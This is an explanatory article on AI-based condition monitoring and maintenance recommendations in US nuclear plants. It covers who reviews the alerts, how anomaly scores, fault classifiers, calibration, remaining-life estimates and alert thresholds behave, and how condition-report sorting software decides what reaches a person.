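# Human responsibility for acting on AI maintenance recommendations in nuclear plants and other critical infrastructure

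## How maintenance is decided and where AI enters

Companies that run nuclear plants, power grids, railways and aircraft use artificial intelligence (AI) to judge the condition of their equipment. The models take in measurements such as temperature and vibration, or written records such as defect reports, and produce recommendations, which here means any output that suggests a fault, a state of health or a maintenance action. A reviewer, who may be an engineer, an operator or a maintenance planner, judges the recommendation before anyone repairs the machine, inspects it or leaves it running. A reviewer who follows bad advice or rejects good advice can leave a failing pump in service or send mechanics to dismantle a sound one. Whether it is fair to hold the reviewer to account depends a good deal on what that person had the authority to decide. In a nuclear plant, several people share that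 authority under arrangements older than most of the AI.

### When to maintain a machine

Corrective maintenance means repairing equipment after it fails. Plants accept it for items that are cheap or have a spare ready, but not for a machine whose failure could stop the reactor.

Calendar-based maintenance, which the industry usually calls preventive maintenance, is done at fixed intervals. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how US nuclear plants have relied on it for years, with staff inspecting, testing, calibrating, replacing and refurbishing equipment on schedule, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance is scheduled according to the equipment's measured or predicted condition. A technician can do it without AI by measuring a motor's vibration every month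 and ordering a new bearing when the readings climb. AI makes it practical to monitor many machines continuously and to get an early estimate of what is wrong.

Walker and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, give labour cost as the main reason for the move away from calendar-based maintenance. They call the calendar-based approach "somewhat successful" but argue that its cost threatens the long-term economics of nuclear plants in a competitive energy market. The trade journal Power Magazine cites the World Nuclear Association as saying that operating and maintenance costs are somewhat higher at nuclear plants than at other thermal plants.

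Retirements are another reason. Power Magazine reports that Ahmed Wafi of the equipment maker Schneider Electric told an industry conference in March 2026 that roughly 40% of plant operators would retire by the end of the decade. His figure covers the power sector broadly, and his company sells a remedy for the problem. People in the industry disagree about what AI should do for the staff who remain. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Trey Lauderdale, who founded the software developer Atomic Canyon, said the aim was to help workers do more, never to replace them. Richard Vilim, a nuclear engineer at Argonne National Laboratory, said in Mint's *Nuclear power is back* that if a machine does some of the lower-level work, "when someone retires, you don't need to replace him or her". A plant that doesn't replace retirees may also lose people who could tell a bad recommendation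 from a good one.

Another, less obvious drawback of calendar-based maintenance is that it can introduce faults. A fixed interval is a guess about the average machine, so mechanics open many machines that need no work. When they open a sound pump, they may misalign its shaft, damage a seal, leave a rag inside or fit a new bearing that happens to be defective. Skipping unnecessary jobs avoids these risks and saves labor costs.

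Estimates of how much plants would gain from the change are still largely projections. Walker and colleagues expect a well-constructed predictive programme to lower costs without compromising safety. After long discussions with one large North American utility, Al Rashdan, Tylecote and colleagues concluded in *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) that researchers still needed to quantify the savings and safety benefits before utilities would adopt the technology widely.

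### One pump, from sensor to repair

Walker and colleagues based their demonstration on the circulating water system at two sites owned by the utility PSEG. Pumps in that system push cooling water through the condenser, where steam from the turbine turns back into water. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bearing in one pump's motor normally runs at 60 °C and has risen to 68 °C over three weeks. Job titles and procedures differ between plants, but a plant in the United States would handle the problem roughly as follows.

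A monitoring engineer sees the alert first, often from a central office that covers several units. The software has flagged a gap between a pump bearing's measured temperature and the temperature it predicts for that load and season. The bearing may still be fine. Staff at the utility in Al Rashdan and colleagues' study regarded sensors as a major cause of unreliable data, and the utility's anomaly detection software struggled to produce a diagnosis despite the sensor problems. A planned change, such as switching off a pump, can also look like a fault, so Walker and colleagues' display puts operating logs beside the trends. The monitoring engineer may dismiss the alert, keep watching or pass it on, but has no authority to stop the pump or order a repair.

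If the engineer believes the reading, the next step is a condition report, the plant's written record of a defect or anomaly. Anyone on site may write one, and it starts the plant's corrective action process. Staff rate the report's importance, now often using sorting software, and send it to the department responsible for it.

For the pump, that means the system engineer, who looks after the whole circulating water system and knows its history. This engineer can ask for an oil sample or a second reading with a portable instrument. The engineer might then advise replacing the bearing now, inspecting it at the next opportunity, or keeping the pump running with a temperature limit at which operators must stop it. The engineer does not authorise any of these steps.

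Work planners turn the advice into a job. They write the instructions, find the parts and the crew, and choose a slot in the schedule. They may reschedule the job within the limits set by its priority. Managers settle conflicts when two urgent jobs need the same people.

Licensed shift management decides what happens on the running plant. The shift manager holds a senior reactor operator licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, and decides whether the pump may come out of service on a particular day, based on the power level and what other equipment is already under repair. The shift manager can also order the pump stopped at any hour, even without a condition report.

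Mechanics then isolate the motor, open it and record the as-found condition, meaning the component's state before any repair. They replace the bearing and test the pump, and the operators return it to service. If the old bearing turns out to be sound, the as-found record is the best available evidence that the alert was false.

### Safety-related equipment and the refuelling outage

US regulations call equipment "safety-related" if it has to keep working during and after the accidents that the plant's designers assumed. It must perform at least one of three functions: keep the boundary around the reactor coolant intact, shut the reactor down and hold it in a safe state, or prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off site to radiation above set limits. An auxiliary feedwater pump, which supplies the steam generators when their normal supply fails, is safety-related, but a circulating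 water pump normally is not.

A warm bearing on the auxiliary feedwater pump would require a faster decision. Shift management would have to make an operability determination, the formal judgement of whether safety equipment with a known defect can still do its job. If it cannot, a time limit in the plant's licence starts, commonly 72 hours where a second set of pumps is available, and operators must begin shutting the reactor down if the repair takes longer. The monitoring engineer's doubts about a sensor matter much more here because they bear on a decision that shift management must make within hours.

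Equipment outside the definition can still matter to safety. Losing several circulating water pumps can force the turbine and then the reactor off line, and an unplanned shutdown puts safety-related equipment to use. But the first consequence of a wrong decision about a circulating water pump is usually lost output. Walker and colleagues' demonstration therefore covers equipment on which mistakes usually have less serious consequences, and their findings may not apply to equipment for which the shift manager faces a legal deadline.

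Much maintenance waits for the refuelling outage. US reactors shut down every 18 to 24 months so that crews can replace part of the fuel, and during those weeks mechanics can reach equipment that is too hot, too radioactive or too important to operations to work on while the reactor is running. A decision to postpone maintenance or inspection, called a deferral, therefore usually moves the work to an outage. The owner sells no electricity from the unit during an outage, and the industry has worked to make outages shorter. Power Magazine gives an average length of 107 days in 1990 and 40 in 2000, and US plants averaged 35 days in 2023. According to Bradley Fox, chief executive of the software company Nuclearn, crews must fit about 15,000 activities into a single outage.

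A job that misses one outage may wait another year and a half or more. The warm bearing may not have to wait that long, because planners can often reduce power and take one circulating water pump out of service between outages. For components that can be reached only during a shutdown, the decision to postpone work depends mostly on a prediction that the part will last until the next outage.

### The AI in use, and how far it has spread

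In October 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI software that year and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length. The count covers quite different kinds of software, so a plant that accepted may have bought only a document search tool, rather than software that predicts pump failures.

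Sensor-based fault models are the oldest kind. Some learn normal operation from healthy data and give an anomaly score, which measures how far current readings depart from normal. Others learn from past faults and identify a likely cause, and some estimate remaining useful life, the time until a component can no longer do its job. Fox told the March conference that the industry had worked on such predictions for 20 to 25 years, starting with simple statistics. Al Rashdan and colleagues list pattern recognition software for detecting anomalies among the tools that utilities already used in 2024.

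The newer diagnostic tools are less established. Walker and colleagues' own program, VIPER, offers several fault models for the circulating water system and uses a language model to explain their results. Idaho offers it under licence, and in 2024 its developers reported growing interest from plant operators. Argonne's PRO-AID also combines fault diagnosis with a language model. Engineers tested it at an Argonne facility for sodium-cooled reactor components and reported in Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* that it diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the problem to operators. According to the article Mint carried in April 2025, no commercial nuclear plant had yet installed it, and Vilim conceded that for old plants the technology was not always obviously worth its cost.

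Tools that sort condition reports have spread fastest, if the figures from Nuclearn, which sells this kind of software, are right. Fox says each reactor generates 5,000 to 7,000 equipment tickets per year, or about 14 to 19 a day, and that the software classifies and routes them without taking up senior engineers' time. He told the conference that almost every US nuclear utility and the whole Canadian fleet used some form of it, while a chart from his company put usage at about 80% of North American operators.

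Language-model assistants answer plain-English questions by searching large collections of documents. In November 2024, Atomic Canyon announced that it had installed an early one, Neutron Enterprise, at the Diablo Canyon plant in California (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). Southern Nuclear employees have built their own assistants with Microsoft's Copilot, and Burkett (2025) reports in *AI at work* thousands of documented uses across the company's plants, including maintenance.

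The most widely offered AI tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Atomic Canyon (2026) developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute, and announced its "fleetwide availability" on 18 August. Plants piloted two functions for six months. The first answers questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and the second finds earlier events at other plants that resemble a present problem. Both cite their sources. A third function would guide users through troubleshooting, which is the closest of the three to a maintenance recommendation. It was still in development in August, with a pilot due later in the year. "Fleetwide availability" means only that member plants may use the assistant, and the announcement does not give the number that do.

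Equipment AI, which Nuclearn (2026) launched on 30 July, spans these categories. It combines sensor data with work history, operator logs, condition reports, procedures and design documents, so an engineer responding to an alarm can see the trend and the paperwork together. For the warm bearing, the engineer might see the temperature curve next to a work order from the last time somebody opened the motor. Nuclearn says the product is live at several nuclear plants and has significantly improved alarm response time and diagnosis speed there. It does not name the plants or publish the size of the improvement or a rate of wrong diagnoses.

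Two consultants who both worked on the 2024 study by Al Rashdan and colleagues are less enthusiastic. In *AI in nuclear operations*, a sponsored article from October 2026, Martin and Tylecote (2026) describe the results at nuclear utilities as mixed, though they see clear trends among the utilities that find value in the technology. Sponsored articles seldom understate a technology's success, so this admission has some value as evidence.

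### What "human in the loop" means

IEEE Spectrum's article stresses that humans supervise the Nuclearn and NIVA language models and that the models are not used in plant operations. Neither product starts or stops a pump, but a diagnosis from Equipment AI can influence whether and when a pump is taken out of service, so this assurance is weaker for maintenance than for control.

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, which means that a recommendation has no effect until a person approves it. The alternative is to let the software act on its own while a person watches and can step in. Suppose a model predicts that a pump's warm bearing will fail and recommends switching to another pump. The two arrangements can look much alike on the operator's screen, but they lead to different results if the operator is busy or unsure and does nothing. The pump keeps running if the switch needs approval,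 whether or not the model was right, while software that can act on its own will already have switched pumps.

Wafi recommends moving to automation in stages, starting with advice that engineers check and then automating one control loop at a time as confidence grows. At the same conference, Cody Falcon of the automation company ABB described a six-level scale, from manual control at zero to unattended operation at five. He put roughly 80% of ABB's customers, across its industries, at levels one and two, and attributed this more to operators' lack of trust than to a shortage of technology. The nuclear tools described here are at the advisory end of the range.

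Even there, approval covers only what the software presents. A fault model that misses the warm bearing produces no recommendation to approve, and a sorting tool that marks the condition report as minor may determine the plant's response before the system engineer opens the report.

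## What a fault or health prediction tells the reviewer

For the warm pump bearing, the software might show the reviewer any of three outputs, illustrated here with invented values. An anomaly score of 4 would mean the readings are unusual for this pump. A fault class, such as "bearing wear, 90%", would name a likely cause. A remaining useful life of 60 days would estimate roughly when the bearing will fail. Reviewers risk confusing these outputs. For instance, a broken thermometer can cause a high anomaly score on a pump that has years of life left.

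### Anomaly scores

Many anomaly detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuild the originals from them. Because the network is trained only on healthy readings, it usually rebuilds faulty ones badly. The anomaly score is the rebuilding error, usually measured as the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the actual and rebuilt readings.

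In an example with invented figures, the warm bearing is at 68 °C and the model estimates 60 °C. On a healthy day the estimate is typically off by 2 °C, so the gap is four times the usual size, which gives 16 when squared. If the model also monitors four normal signals that contribute 1 each, the score is the average of all five, which is 4. With nineteen normal signals, the same bearing would produce a score of only 1.75. The score therefore means little outside its own model, and a reviewer can't rank two pumps by comparing scores from two different detectors.

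Someone also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. NRC staff did this for a detector of simulated faults in recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor Recirculation Pumps*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on four hours of simulated full-power operation and first set the threshold at the largest error in that data. Ordinary variation triggered alerts at that threshold, so they doubled it. The detector then caught the fault in all 27 test runs, after 7.4 seconds on average. But a higher threshold makes small faults easier to miss, and the simulated runs don't show how the detector would perform on a real plant's noisier readings.

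A score leaves out the cause, the severity and the time available. *Process Anomaly Detection for Sparsely Labeled Events in Nuclear Power Plants*, a technical report for the US Department of Energy, notes that the vast majority of anomalies need some investigation, which is sometimes time-consuming. Austin Crook and Scott Nedrow of the engineering company Curtiss-Wright described a typical case at an NRC meeting in May 2026, in slides published with Iyengar (2026), *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*. Monitoring staff noticed that the oil in a bearing had warmed by about 20 °F and asked the plant to check the cooler. The real cause was an oil pump that had tripped without an alarm. The control system still showed the pump running, so it took a check at the pump itself to establish that it had stopped.

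### Fault classes

A fault classifier needs labelled examples of each condition it is to recognise. From a new set of readings it calculates a raw score for every class, and many classifiers convert those scores to percentages with the softmax function:

p(class i) = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

For example, raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 for bearing wear, misalignment and low oil become 84%, 11% and 4%. The function always divides the full 100% (apart from rounding) among the classes on its list. If the real fault is a loose mounting bolt, which isn't on the list, the 84% still goes to bearing wear.

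The NRC staff's classifier had six pump faults to choose from and no class for normal operation, so it would have named a fault even on a healthy pump. Villarreal and colleagues therefore ran it only after the anomaly detector had raised an alert, and it labelled all 27 test faults correctly. When they added a seventh fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube, performance fell, and the addition also affected how the classifier learned the original six faults. The seven measurements they had selected carried too little information about the leak for more training to help much.

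Salem, the plant in Walker and colleagues' demonstration, had a milder version of the same difficulty. When debris clogs the condenser there, inlet pressure rises, but staff were still recording it by hand, so the online data lacked one of the main symptoms.

### Four cases at Salem

In September 2024, Walker and colleagues published their tests of VIPER, which used pump data from Salem for 2009 to 2020. The plant takes its cooling water from the Delaware River, and grass, debris and marine life come in with it. One of the most common problems is fouling of the waterboxes, the chambers through which water enters and leaves the condenser tubes.

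VIPER runs three models on the same readings. The random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts readings by a series of yes-or-no questions. The support vector model uses the training examples closest to the boundary between conditions, and the neural network passes the readings through layers of weighted sums. All three were trained on records of healthy operation, waterbox fouling and a fault in the diffuser, the fixed part of a pump that guides water away from the spinning impeller. When the models disagree, VIPER can take a majority vote. Walker and colleagues also considered using the most confident model's answer, which they call soft voting, although elsewhere that term usually means averaging the models' probabilities.

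| Actual condition | Diagnoses | Majority vote | Most confident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | All three models: healthy | Right | Right |
| Waterbox fouling | All three models: fouling | Right | Right |
| Diffuser fault | Random forest and neural network: diffuser fault; support vector model: fouling | Right | Right |
| Waterbox fouling | Neural network: fouling; the other two missed it | Wrong | Right |

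In the last case the fouling was real, and a reviewer who went with the majority would have had the wrong diagnosis. The rise in water temperature across the condenser carried the most weight in all three models, yet their diagnoses differed. Walker and colleagues don't explain why two of them were wrong. Voting works best when the models' errors are unrelated, and these three were trained on the same records, with the same gaps.

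The licensing page for Idaho National Laboratory's *VIPER* lists voting as a feature that makes diagnoses more robust. In these four cases, the majority vote did worse than the neural network alone. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that if the network always outperformed the others, running it alone would take less computing.

The four cases show a reviewer what disagreement between models looks like, but they don't measure accuracy, because the developers chose them and because a method that is right only three times in four would still get all four right nearly a third of the time. They also don't establish that a reviewer should follow the most confident model. That rule would have failed in the fourth case if either of the mistaken models had reported higher confidence than the neural network.

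Walker and colleagues also trained an autoencoder only on Salem data from healthy operation. It detected fouling with moderate success but missed every instance of the diffuser fault. Two of the three classifiers, which had learned from examples of that fault, identified it. So a normal anomaly score isn't enough to conclude that a pump is healthy, especially when an operator has heard or smelled something odd.

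Field results for VIPER since September 2024 are hard to find, but related studies have continued on similar equipment. *Condition-Based Maintenance of a Circulating Water System* (Godbole, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied machine learning to a Canadian plant. *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training* (Ifeanyi and Coble) tested detectors trained only on healthy data, using real readings of pump screen fouling from 2014 and 2018 at Hope Creek, Salem's neighbour. A detector that measures distance from the centre of the healthy data showed promise when conditions shifted. Because the study used old recordings, it couldn't show how often plant staff would have dismantled a sound pump.

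### Calibration and rare faults

In Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022), *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, a random forest diagnosed waterbox fouling at Salem with 82% confidence. A reviewer can read that figure as the probability that the diagnosis is correct only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In that case, about 82 of every 100 diagnoses made with 82% confidence are correct.

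A plant can check this by grouping past predictions by confidence and comparing each group with what mechanics found. Suppose mechanics opened 50 pumps after predictions of about 90% and found the predicted fault in 35, or 70%. Until someone corrects the model, reviewers should treat its 90% as about 70%. Even predictions with 100% confidence need this check. A random forest can give 100% when all its trees agree, but the trees were trained on the same data and can all be wrong.

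Good calibration isn't enough to make a model useful. Fouling accounts for 21% of the Salem records that engineers labelled either healthy or fouled. A model that gave each of those records a 21% chance of fouling would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to decide which pump to open.

Predictions of rare faults are harder to check because there are few past cases to compare them with. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports 174,413 healthy records at Salem and 46,286 with waterbox fouling, but only 502 with the diffuser fault. Even that count overstates the evidence, because the records are hourly. The 502 records cover about three weeks of pump time and may come from a handful of breakdowns. A 90% confidence in a diffuser fault is based on this small sample.

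The same 2023 report shows that an excess of healthy data can make a model miss faults. Six kinds of model were trained to recognise fouling on five groups of pumps and tested on the sixth, to measure recall, the share of real fouling that a model catches. When healthy and fouled records were equal in number, the decision trees' median recall was 98%. With five healthy records for every fouled one, it was zero, because the trees tended to label everything healthy. The neural networks' recall fell much less, from 97% to 82%.

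A vendor could describe such a decision tree as 83% accurate because five in six records are healthy. Recall is more informative here, but it doesn't account for false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how common the fault is, which is called the base rate.

### Unfamiliar readings and changed machines

A model can also be well calibrated on past readings and fail on new ones. Walker and colleagues tested this in 2023 with data from what they describe as a condensate pump. They trained models to predict the temperature of the motor's windings using only records in which the cooling water had warmed by 15 °F or less, then tested them on 972 records in which it had warmed by more. Each prediction came with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95 times in 100.

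The random forest's intervals contained the true value for 43% of the test records closest to the training data and 4% of the farthest. One support vector model reached 100% on distant records, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. Another predicted nearly the same temperature for all the most distant records, with narrow intervals that never contained the true value. An engineer who saw only such an interval would have taken it for a precise prediction.

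Software can run a separate check for unfamiliar readings. In the 2023 test, a method called an isolation forest flagged 94% of the 972 records as unlike the training data. All of them were unfamiliar by design, so the figure doesn't show how often the method would raise a false warning. That rate matters because reviewers soon learn to ignore a warning that is always on. In VIPER's later test, a similar check classed the readings as unfamiliar in all four cases, even for the healthy pump that every model diagnosed correctly. Walker and colleagues suspected that the check had fitted the uneven training data too closely.

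Readings often become unfamiliar because the plant is operating differently. Yun, Jiang and colleagues expect current detectors to be highly effective at stable full power, where plants have extensive data, and their paper, *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients*, deals with the harder periods when conditions are changing. The NRC staff didn't test their detector at reduced power. Giancarlo Lenci of the software company Metroscope gave an example at the meeting where Iyengar presented. A diagnostic model for steady operation had found an unexplained loss of 6 megawatts and attributed it to a leaking drain, but couldn't identify the valve. A second model, built for start-ups, traced the loss to three drain valves that had stayed open, and operators recovered the output. Lenci was selling the software, but his example is plausible, and it suggests that reviewers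 could ask which operating state a model was built for.

Bearings at Salem run hotter in summer, and Walker and colleagues warn that as summers get warmer, old data may no longer represent current conditions.

Sensors fail as well. Farber and Al Rashdan's *ALARM*, an Idaho program for detecting anomalies, covers both equipment failures and sensors that read consistently high or drift over time. An alert can therefore correctly identify an anomaly while the machine is fine. Stuck sensors are more dangerous because they can hide a fault. If the thermometer on the warm bearing had frozen at 60 °C, its reading would look normal while the bearing overheated. Crook and Nedrow list "flatlined" instruments among the problems that monitoring has caught.

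Farber and Agarwal (2024) expect an anomaly score to rise as a problem develops and fall once maintenance has resolved it. Repairs also change a machine's normal behaviour, so if the score stays high after mechanics replace a pump's bearing, they may have missed the cause, or the new bearing may run at a different temperature. Engineers can retrain the model on data from the repaired pump, but if they do it too early, they risk teaching it that a remaining fault is normal. The same can happen without a repair if they keep updating the model while a bearing slowly wears out.

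### Remaining useful life

The simplest way to estimate remaining useful life is to extend a trend until it reaches a limit. The bearing in the invented example warmed by 8 °C in 21 days. If operators must stop the pump at 90 °C and the temperature keeps rising at that rate, the bearing has about 58 days left. Worn bearings often heat up faster towards the end, so it may have less time than this estimate.

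Statistical methods fit a curve to the failure times of similar components. In the slides published with Iyengar's, Jake Farber of Idaho National Laboratory describes using Weibull or lognormal distributions, two standard curves for lifetimes, to calculate the chance that equipment will still be operating safely after a given time. Other models learn from sensor records that continue until a component fails. Nuclear plants have few of these records because they try to replace important parts before failure.

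In Idaho's work on these pumps, predicting remaining life is less developed than diagnosing faults. The 2023 version of VIPER forecast individual readings 24 hours ahead. It did not yet estimate time to failure, though its developers had reserved space for that estimate on the screen.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model gives the warm bearing a median remaining life of 60 days and the refuelling outage starts in 45. It's tempting to conclude that the bearing will last with 15 days to spare. But the median is only the point by which half of such bearings would have failed. The chance of an earlier failure depends on how widely the failure times vary. If they follow a lognormal distribution, their logarithms form a normal bell curve. With a spread of 0.5, meaning the standard deviation of those logarithms, the calculation is:

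P(failure before day 45) = Φ(ln(45/60) / 0.5) = Φ(−0.575) ≈ 0.28

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The bearing has about a 28% chance of failing before the outage, although the median falls after it. With the same median, the chance would be 12% if the spread were 0.25 and 39% if it were 1. A reviewer who sees only "60 days" can't tell which of these chances applies. The outage date matters as much as the spread, since a two-week delay would raise the original 28% to 49%.

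The estimate also depends on what counts as failure, which may mean reaching a temperature limit or seizing. It assumes that the pump will carry much the same load as the pumps that the data came from. A sudden loss of oil could destroy the bearing next week, but that would not show that a 60-day estimate of wear was wrong.

### Prediction intervals

Engineers can use conformal prediction to put an interval around a prediction based on the model's past errors, without assuming a lognormal curve. Suppose they know when 19 similar bearings failed and kept those bearings out of the training data. They run the model on each one, record how many days each prediction was off by, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval they take the 18th error, because 18 is 90% of 20, one more than the number of bearings. If that error is 25 days, a prediction of 60 days becomes an interval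 of 35 to 85 days. An outage on day 45 falls inside the interval, so failure before the outage is a real possibility, though the interval doesn't give its probability.

Under the right conditions, intervals made this way contain the true failure date at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces wide intervals. The main condition is exchangeability, which means that the new bearing must be comparable to a random draw from the same group as the other 19. A new supplier or a change in pump load can break that condition. It would not have held in the 2023 temperature test, where the researchers deliberately chose test records from outside the training range. Hourly readings from one failing pump also don't count as separate cases. Leaving out bearings that mechanics replaced early tends to skew the sample toward those that failed sooner. Some versions of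 the method handle incomplete lifetimes, but they need further assumptions.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all bearings. The reviewer is usually looking at a worn bearing, and the intervals could miss half of the badly worn ones and still reach 90% overall if they were right for nearly every bearing in good condition.

Other intervals have no such guarantee. For their support vector models, Walker and colleagues calculated the 95% range from the spread among 100 versions of the model, each trained on a different sample. If all 100 are wrong in the same way, the range will be narrow but will miss the true value.

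### Questions to put to a prediction

A monitoring engineer can answer some of these in minutes. Others need the developer or vendor, preferably before the plant starts using the model.

- Is the fault that worries us one the model can detect at all, and do its inputs include the measurements that would reveal it?
- Has anyone confirmed the key reading with another instrument or by going to look?
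- What has changed since the training data ended? The shift log and recent work orders will show a repair or a switch to reduced power that the model may not account for.
- When the model reported this much confidence before, how often did mechanics find the fault it named? How many separate breakdowns is that answer based on?
- If several models disagree, which of them has the better record on this particular fault?
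- For remaining life, what counts as failure, and what is the chance of it before the date when we could next do the work?
- What would we expect to see in the next day or week if the prediction is wrong, and can the pump safely run that long?

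## Which alerts and defect reports reach a person

A monitoring engineer can question a prediction only if the software shows it. Most monitoring software raises an alert when a score passes a threshold, and nobody looks closely at pumps that score below it. Choosing the threshold is therefore a safety decision, even if a developer makes it long before the fault and no shift manager signs off on it. Plants now filter written defect reports and inspection data in much the same way.

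### Missed faults and false alarms

The table uses invented figures to show what a utility's engineers would see at three thresholds if 100 of its 10,000 pumps had a developing fault.

| Threshold | Faulty pumps flagged | Faulty pumps missed | Healthy pumps flagged | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |

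Raising the threshold from low to high prevents 1,386 false alarms but leaves 28 more faults without an alert. Engineers need a better model or another measurement to reduce both kinds of error. The right compromise also depends on the pump. A plant might accept many false alarms on a safety-related auxiliary feedwater pump but far fewer on a circulating water pump.

The last column often surprises people. At the middle threshold the software detects 90% of faults and flags only 5% of healthy pumps, yet 85% of its alerts are false. Bayes' rule gives the reason. The share of pumps that are both faulty and flagged equals P(alert) × P(fault given alert), and it also equals P(fault) × P(alert given fault). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(alert) gives:

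P(fault given alert) = P(alert given fault) × P(fault) / P(alert)

Both faulty and healthy pumps trigger alerts, so P(alert) is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585. The chance that an alert comes from a faulty pump is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%. Most alerts are false because healthy pumps are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the faulty ones.

An alert at that threshold is still useful, because it raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 15%. If a technician then checks with a portable instrument that has the same error rates, and it also indicates a fault, the chance rises to about 77%. This assumes that the two checks fail independently; a second reading from the same faulty thermometer would add almost no information.

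The base rate matters just as much when one model looks for several faults. Waterbox fouling made up 21% of the healthy and fouled records at Salem, while the diffuser fault made up about 0.2% of all labelled records. If a detector caught 90% of each fault and wrongly flagged 5% of the other records, about 83% of its fouling alerts would be correct, but only 4% of its diffuser alerts would be. An engineer who had learned to trust the fouling alerts could easily trust the diffuser alerts too much.

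Bayes' rule also gives the chance that an unflagged pump is faulty. At the middle threshold the software leaves 9,415 pumps unflagged, and 10 of them are faulty, or about 1 in 1,000. The chance was 1 in 100 before the check, so the lack of an alert is good evidence that any one pump is sound. But the ten faults remain, and engineers who rely on the software have no reason to look for them. The lack of an alert is also much weaker evidence against a fault that the model detects poorly, such as the diffuser fault that Salem's autoencoder never caught.

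### Alarm fatigue

Someone has to deal with the 495 false alerts. People who receive many false alarms tend to answer later or less often, an effect called alarm fatigue. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton measured it in a laboratory experiment in 1995. They gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students responded at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, so when 25% were true, they answered about 25% of them.

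If engineers behaved like that with alerts that are 15% true, and chose which to answer at random, they would catch about 14 of the 100 faulty pumps instead of 90. They should do better, because they can look at a trend before they dismiss an alert. Even so, lowering the alert threshold can reduce the number of faults a team catches. A team with time to check only half its alerts at the low threshold would find about 49 faults, while a team that checked every alert at the high threshold would find 70.

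Operators can also receive more alarms than anyone could read. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two or three seconds, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The refinery is a poor guide to the workload of monitoring engineers at a nuclear plant, who usually have hours or days to respond, but it shows why a false alarm rate should be stated per unit of time. Software that checked a healthy pump every hour, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would on average raise more than one false alarm a day on that pump alone.

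### Sorting condition reports

A typical US plant may log 10,000 or more entries a year in its corrective action programme, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The entries cover anything from broken office chairs to leaks, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Traditionally, a screening committee sorts them. EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) describes a plant where five or six people met four times a week, with input from 20 to 30 others, to screen about 9,000 reports a year at roughly $112 each. Nuclearn's founders, Bradley Fox and Jerrold Vincent, led the study, which the company wrote under contract to EPRI. They had a product to sell, but they are frank about how sorting software fails.

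The software reads the free text of a condition report along with fields such as the equipment number. Its models were trained on tens of thousands of past reports and the decisions people made about them. They predict whether a new report describes a "condition adverse to quality", which broadly means a defect or departure from requirements that could affect safety, and which department should handle it. They may also predict what work should follow. Simple keyword rules do badly at this. A rule that searches for "high-pressure safety injection", an emergency cooling system, will also catch a report that an operator was late for training on that system.

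Each prediction comes with a confidence figure. If the figure is above a cut-off, the software enters the decision and the report skips the committee; otherwise, people decide. At one utility in EPRI's survey, reports that skipped the committee still went to management review, where a manager could catch a mistake. An automatic "no" can have more effect in a narrower check, such as whether a breakdown counts as a functional failure under the Maintenance Rule, because the check ends there if nobody reviews the answer. The Maintenance Rule is the US regulation that requires plants to monitor how well their maintenance works.

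EPRI gives a formula for the most economical cut-off. At confidence p, automating a report brings a saving with probability p and the cost of an error with probability 1 − p. The two balance when:

p = cost of a wrong decision / (saving from a right decision + cost of a wrong decision)

In EPRI's example, a right decision saves $100 and a wrong one costs $2,400, so the cut-off is 96%. The $2,400 may be too low, because EPRI notes that such estimates usually count only direct costs, such as reclassifying the report later. If, to use invented figures, one wrong decision in 100 also left a defect in place that caused a $1 million loss, the average error would cost $12,400 and the cut-off would rise to 99.2%. A plant that leaves equipment failures out of the calculation will therefore automate too much.

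The formula also requires confidence figures to be well calibrated, and EPRI warns that they almost always aren't. EPRI therefore advises plants to start with a much higher cut-off and lower it slowly. It also suggests sending some reports to people regardless of the confidence figure, including reports about safety culture or unlike anything in the training data.

The chance of an error in a report also grows with the number of fields the software fills in. If each field is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, every field will be right in about 86% of reports with three fields and 60% of reports with ten.

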